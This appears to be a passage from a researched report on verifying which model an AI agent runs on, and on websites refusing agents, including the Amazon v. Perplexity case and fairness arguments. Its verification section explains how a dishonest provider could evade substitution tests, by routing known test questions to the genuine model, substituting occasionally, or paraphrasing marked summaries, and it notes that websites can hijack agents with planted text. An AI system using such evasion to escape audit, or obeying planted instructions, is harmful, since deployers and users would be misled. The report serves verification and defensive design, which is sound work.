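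Classifiers that compared writing style couldn't tell original models from quantised copies. They were right between 48% and 52% of the time, which is about chance, although earlier researchers had used the same approach to distinguish entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Standard ability tests didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one of them, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise a well-known test and send its questions to the genuine model.

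A statistical test compares a set of answers from the interface with a set from a trusted copy of the model. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The test averages *k* over pairs of answers within each set and between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{trusted, trusted}} + \bar{k}_{\text{interface, interface}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{trusted, interface}}$$

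If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the result.

A provider can defeat this test by using the cheaper model for only some requests. The expected difference that the test measures is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted, so substituting one request in five produces only 4% of the difference that full substitution would. In the experiments, the test detected substitution at that rate about as rarely as it raises false alarms. The test can also flag an honest provider, because different software can produce different answers from the same weights.

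Token probabilities are much stronger evidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the interface returns these probabilities, an auditor can run its own copy of the promised model on the same text and compare the results. Even quantisation makes a visible difference. But the auditor needs a copy of the weights, which rules out most leading commercial models, and different hardware or software also changes the probabilities slightly. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no token probabilities, and none returned all of them.

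A refund desk might not mind a quantised copy if it behaves much like the original. It should worry more about a model from a different family, which is also easier to detect. But the desk usually can't access the interface behind a customer's agent, so the deployer would have to run these audits and share the results.

### An auditor who prepares in advance

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs more cooperation than an output test but less than secure hardware. A trusted auditor gets access to each model once, before the service starts. For each model, the auditor picks a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often. The add-on affects only the short summary of the model's reasoning that the service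 shows beside the answer.

Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary, *C*, and compares the count with the average μ and standard deviation σ for genuine summaries of that length:

$$Z = \frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, if genuine summaries contain 110 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a summary with 60 is five standard deviations below average. The provider doesn't know the list, so it can't easily make another model's summaries pass.

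The researchers tested four small open-weight models and set the threshold so that 1% of genuine summaries would raise a false alarm. The method caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the type of task, and 87% for the hardest pair of models. The add-on hardly changed the quality of the answers.

Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection to 79% on average. A substitute model that had learned from genuine summaries passed the test up to 63% of the time. The method also verifies only the source of the summary, so a provider could produce the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

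### How attestation works

Attestation uses secure hardware to prove which software is running. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could set it up:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine, a software version of a computer, in a protected part of the processor. The hardware stops even the provider from reading or changing the machine's memory. It extends the same protection to the graphics chip that runs the model.
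2. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its core software. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the original. The core software then checks the files on the disk.
3. The program that runs the model calculates a hash of the weights and compares it with the expected one for that model.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the protected machine.
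5. The processor signs a report of what it has measured. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and uses the program's public key to confirm that it is talking to that machine.

Outsiders must be able to inspect the program that loads the weights, because they can learn little from the hash of an unknown program. The weights can stay secret, and customers can still confirm that the same name always refers to the same weights. This makes certificates more useful. If an evaluator records the hash of the model it tested, an institution can confirm that the agent runs on that model and not on a later version.

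Attestation can be reliable even if the provider is dishonest, as long as the chip has no serious flaw. It can also run with little slowdown. In a test with a small Llama model, it reduced output per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The greater obstacle is that providers need suitable hardware and must agree to offer the reports.

### What proof of the weights leaves open

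A deployer could rent an attested model and instruct it to report late parcels as damaged. The refund claims would be false even though the hash of the weights matched.

To rule this out, the deployer would have to run the scaffold in a protected machine too, so that the hardware could measure its code, prompt and list of tools. The agent would also have to sign its requests with a key from that machine. Otherwise, the deployer could show the refund desk a report from one machine and send the requests from another.

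Some parts are hard to cover even then. The hardware can measure the code that stores an agent's memories, but this doesn't show whether a stored memory is harmless. A tool may be a website that someone else can rewrite at any time. The user's instructions are private and differ from one task to the next.

A hash also doesn't show whether a prompt is good. Someone has to read the prompt, test it, or keep a record of how agents using it behave. The hashes could support the configuration binding described earlier, but institutions would still have to decide which changes should reset an agent's record.

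| Method | What it can identify | Main cost | Who must cooperate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing fingerprint | Product or framework | New data as agents change | Nobody | The model, unknown agents |
| Preference questions | Model version | Reference answers for each version | The agent, by answering | The scaffold |
| Tests on output text | Whether a different model is answering | Many queries and trusted answers for comparison | Nobody, if the auditor can use the interface | Quantised copies, occasional substitution |
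| Token probabilities | Even small changes to the weights | Running a trusted copy | The provider, by revealing them | Models with secret weights |
| Marked summaries | One of the models set up in advance | An add-on for each model | The provider and a trusted auditor | Who wrote the answer itself |
| Attested weights | The exact weights | Secure hardware and slightly slower output | The provider | Prompt, tools and memory |
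| Attested weights and scaffold | The weights, code, prompt and list of tools | Secure hardware for both, and a new report after each change | The provider and the deployer | Changing memory, outside tools, the user's honesty |

If a developer warned of a flaw in one model version, a shop that had kept attestation reports could immediately look up which agents ran on it. It could try to identify the others by asking them preference questions, although some would refuse to answer. It would then have to estimate how many of the remaining unidentified agents ran on the flawed version and count them toward that version's exposure limit.

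## May institutions refuse a whole class of agents, and who bears the cost?

An institution that doesn't want to investigate agents can refuse whole classes of them, as many websites already do. A refusal can be legal but still unfair, since most of the people whose agents it shuts out may be honest.

### How often websites turn agents away

De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tested how websites treat openly automated agents. In September 2026, they sent two automated visitors to 555 websites belonging to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. One visitor was a simple program that downloads pages, and the other was a browser running without a screen. Both gave a name and a link to the researchers' company, and neither tried to get past a refusal.

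| Result for the home page | Simple program | Automated browser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| Challenged or refused | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| Empty page, no response, or closed to bots by the site's published rules | 9.0% | 4.3% |

At 105 sites (19%), neither visitor could read the home page. This happened at 8% of sports sites and venues, 29% of retailers and 43% of travel companies, although there were only 35 travel companies. If retailers treated a new shopping agent the same way and it tried five of them at random, it could enter all five only about 18% of the time.

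These visitors didn't sign their requests and hadn't registered with any screening service, so an established agent might be refused less often. The researchers didn't send a disguised visitor for comparison, so the results don't show whether sites refused these visitors because they declared themselves.

The researchers studied four large merchants more closely. Three of them refused both declared visitors on the pages with offers. But an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. Although the visits differed in other ways, a deployer might well conclude that an agent gets further if it looks like a person.

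Even after getting in, the agents couldn't confirm from any of the four merchants' published terms that a purchase would meet their instructions. One resort didn't say whether its nightly price included tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether a stay was within budget. In a separate sample of 330 merchants with online stores, automatic rules could work out the full price at only 18. An audit suggested that the rules were often too strict, so the true number is probably higher.

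An agent that overspends because a shop left out the tax will look careless. An institution that counts disputed purchases against a class of agents could be blaming the class for merchants' vague terms, though de Valois-Franklin and colleagues didn't test whether such omissions lead to disputes.

### Blocking by name and by default

Some blocking rules name the operator. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had taken steps against crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk, from companies such as Meta, Google and Perplexity. Amazon then added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", which ChatGPT uses to look up live information.

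A list of banned names is weak protection against fraud, because a fraudster's agent can give a false name or none. It mostly stops well-known companies that identify their agents honestly. A list of approved names keeps the fraudster out, but it also excludes every honest deployer the institution hasn't yet approved.

Companies that screen traffic for many sites influence these decisions through their default settings. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers in July 2025 unless a site permits them. One reason was that crawlers collect many pages but send sites few visitors. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was collecting 73,000 pages for every human visitor that Anthropic sent to a site. This objection is about how little sites get in return, so it would apply equally to an honest crawler.

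Default blocking now also applies to agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that, on new domains, one large network blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages that show adverts. Site owners can choose finer controls, such as Cloudflare's rule for signed agents, but an owner who never checks the settings may refuse agents without having decided to.

Many sites may also refuse the same agents because they rely on the same few screening services. In the survey of 555 sites, 119 challenged or refused at least one visitor. Of these, 91 used an identifiable screening service, and 61 of those 91 used the same one.

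Suppose ten shops sell the same lamp, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a certain agent. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse it is about one in ten million. If all ten follow the judgement of a single service with the same 20% error rate, the chance is 20%.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case concerns an agent that didn't identify itself. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity about a year before the lawsuit to stop using AI agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet.

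Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant's requests a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

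Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws by using Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

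On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

The main question was who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also decided that the user who gave the assistant its task, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

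The judges used this reasoning to distinguish an earlier case that Judge Chesney had relied on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The panel found that Comet's users, by contrast, reached Amazon through their own computers.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

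On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity, said the August decision was legally and technically correct.

### What the ruling leaves open

At an early stage of the case, the judges ruled on what counts as access under two laws and sent the case back to the lower court. They didn't say that websites must admit agents. They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for civil wrongs, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

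That footnote could hurt users, who often have a contract with a website even when the agent's developer does not. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also thinks a company might become legally responsible for access if it does enough to help its agent's users, although nobody knows how much help is enough.

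In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showed users a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. It also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

For now, American law gives deployers little reason to identify their agents. Under the August ruling, a deployer in Perplexity's position probably doesn't break the CFAA by leaving its agent unlabeled, and labeling the agent makes it easy to block. Successful contract claims could change this, but some of the burden might fall on users who never read the terms.

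### Is it unfair to judge people by their agents?

A customer with a genuine refund claim might object that the retailer should treat people as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer answered this kind of objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all judgement generalises. One of his examples is a ban on pit bulls, which is hard on owners of gentle dogs. But a temperament test for each dog would generalise too, because it assumes that dogs that behave well in the test usually behave well elsewhere. A photo check on refund claims also generalises in this way.

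The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. An institution that has a good record of a particular agent would therefore wrong the agent's user by judging the agent only by its class.

Reuben Binns, who studies fairness in automated decisions, discusses both replies and defends a narrower idea of individual justice, in which a person with discretion considers whether the general rule overlooked something about the case. An institution can offer this by letting refused users appeal to a member of staff, even if software makes the first decision.

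Whether a check is reasonably available depends on its price and accuracy. The gift card shop gains $2 on an honest request and loses $200 on a dishonest one, so it refuses a class that is only 20% honest. With a perfect $0.50 check, it could serve the 200 honest customers among 1,000 for a net cost of $100, or 50 cents per honest customer. With the error-prone check, it would lose about $32,000 and serve only 180 of them, at a cost of $179 each. A customer could fairly expect the shop to spend 50 cents to treat them as an individual, but not $179.

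The customer could also offer to pay for the check. If the shop charged 50 cents for each perfect check, it would make money even on this class, and honest users could decide whether access was worth the fee.

Users can also object to a refusal because they may not have chosen the model or even know which one they are using. A deployer can switch models without telling its customers, and employees use whatever agent their employer bought. An institution that refuses a model family should therefore tell users why, so that they can complain to the deployer or choose another product.

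Refusing an agent is usually less serious than refusing a person. People whose agents Amazon blocks can still shop there themselves, which may take them an extra ten minutes. The loss is greater for people who can't easily use the website because of a disability, or who are applying to a public office that offers no other convenient way to apply. If, for example, 30% of blind customers and 5% of others shop through agents, a ban affects blind customers at six times the rate of others, even if nobody intended that.

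Phelps's original examples of statistical discrimination concerned race and sex, which affect how people are treated throughout their lives. Lippert-Rasmussen reserves the word "discrimination" for groups whose membership matters in many social settings. Users of a particular AI model aren't such a group, but their model can be a proxy for one. If most people who use a certain Chinese model are Chinese, a shop that refuses its agents is mostly refusing Chinese customers. The shop would need much stronger evidence of misconduct to justify this than to justify refusing a random tenth of agents.

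### The case for refusing

An institution that admits agents may have to pay for fraud, handle disputes and limit its losses in case many agents fail at once. It didn't choose the model, and it can't inspect the scaffold. A shop that can't afford these costs has a good reason to refuse agents, as long as it doesn't rely on beliefs it could easily have checked.

Amazon also argues from consent, comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Its objections to Muse are more specific, and some depend more on the agent's conduct than others.

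| Amazon's objection to Muse | Would it apply to an agent that always behaved well? | Possible remedy short of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't identify itself while browsing | No | Signed requests |
| It appears to capture and store customers' login details | Partly, since a thief could still steal them | A limited permission in place of a password |
| It scrapes account data | Only if the user hadn't allowed it | Limits on what the agent may read |
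| It bypasses personalised shopping pages | Yes | A commission or fee |

Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Meta also began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks after the block, which partly addresses the first objection.

The last objection has little to do with trust. SiliconANGLE suggests that the real issue may be the tens of billions of dollars in advertising that Amazon could lose, because adverts don't work unless people see the products. Amazon also has its own agents. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, one of them, Buy for Me, can complete purchases from other retailers within Amazon's app. The article adds that Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future.

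A retailer can have both a genuine security concern and a commercial reason to exclude rivals. If it published the conditions an agent must meet, outsiders could learn more about its motives by checking whether it admitted every agent that met them. Security would be a less convincing explanation if it refused a competitor's agent that met the conditions.

Bandara and colleagues argue against blanket blocking. They think an agent acting for a person should have the same access rights as that person. They say the agent should identify itself, and websites should limit how many requests it makes instead of excluding it.

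This works well for reading public pages, where an agent differs from its user mainly in speed. It works less well for payments and refunds, because a website can hijack an agent with planted text that the agent's user would have ignored. A customer's right to enter a shop doesn't settle whether the shop must accept every request from the customer's software.

### Who pays for a refusal

Refusing a class may be the best choice for an institution but not for everyone overall. Suppose the gift card shop has no check, so it refuses a class that is 98% honest. For every 1,000 requests, it avoids $4,000 of fraud and gives up $1,960 of profit, so it is $2,040 better off than if it had trusted them all. But it also turns away 980 honest customers. If each of them loses more than about $2.08 by not being able to use their agent, their combined loss is greater than the shop's gain.

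In that case, the shop could admit the class and add a surcharge of $2.10, which would just cover its losses. Honest customers would then pay for other people's fraud, much as honest policyholders pay for false insurance claims. But if a quarter of the honest customers left over the surcharge, the shop would lose about $990, because people with stolen cards wouldn't mind the surcharge and would stay.

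Lists of approved names hurt new deployers most. If each approval takes ten hours of work, getting approved by 500 shops takes 5,000 hours. A company with 100 people to spare could finish in little more than a week, while a founder working alone would need two and a half years. Shared approval schemes would reduce this work, provided the large deployers don't control who gets in.

People who use open-weight models often have no developer to vouch for their agents, since anyone can alter the weights. A fraudster who wants a model without safeguards might use the same model family, which gives the institution a reason to distrust the whole class. A careful user could in theory use secure hardware to prove exactly which weights their agent runs on, but someone running an agent on an old laptop probably couldn't.

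Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, which develops open AI models, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. Smaller developers have an interest in the case because each large website that requires permission is another company they must persuade.

Some people run a model at home because they don't want any company to see what they buy. Others, such as people who have fled a violent partner, need to hide their identity. If institutions admit only agents with a named owner, these people must either give up the agent or risk being identified. The lasting pseudonyms described earlier would help them.

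Institutions can also harm themselves by refusing small classes of agents. If users respond by moving to the three largest model families, more of each institution's business will depend on models that could fail together, which is the risk that exposure limits are meant to control.

Refusing agents also sends business elsewhere. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse while Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' online shops, welcomed it. If Muse's users turn out to be profitable customers, other retailers will have a reason to follow Shopify. Competition is less likely to correct a mistaken refusal by a public office, a dominant marketplace or a screening service that many competitors share.

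### Can agents protect buyers from discrimination?

*Private Again*, the July 2026 article on discrimination law quoted earlier, argues that agents can shield buyers from discrimination. An agent can ask for a price before it reveals whom it represents, so the seller can't base that price on the buyer's race, sex or accent. The Boston Symphony Orchestra's audition screen works in a similar way, and the field experiments by Bartoš and colleagues on applicants' names suggest that hiding the buyer's identity could make a real difference.

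A ban on agents removes this protection and does the most harm to the people who need it most. Amazon's accusation that agents bypass its personalised pages illustrates the conflict. A shop can use such pages to suggest a customer's usual coffee, but it could also use them to show people different offers based on what it has guessed about them.

The protection is incomplete even when institutions admit agents. A delivery address or a login can reveal a lot about the buyer. The choice of agent can also suggest how wealthy the buyer is, since someone who pays $200 a month for an assistant is probably richer than someone who uses a free one. A seller could charge the first person more on that basis alone.

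Individual verification can weaken the protection too. Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $300 on a coat, and the shop asks for proof of that permission. If the proof includes the limit, the shop learns how much the buyer is willing to pay and could raise a $220 price to $295. A better credential would confirm only that the buyer has authorised this purchase at this price, and the agent would show it after the shop had committed to the price.
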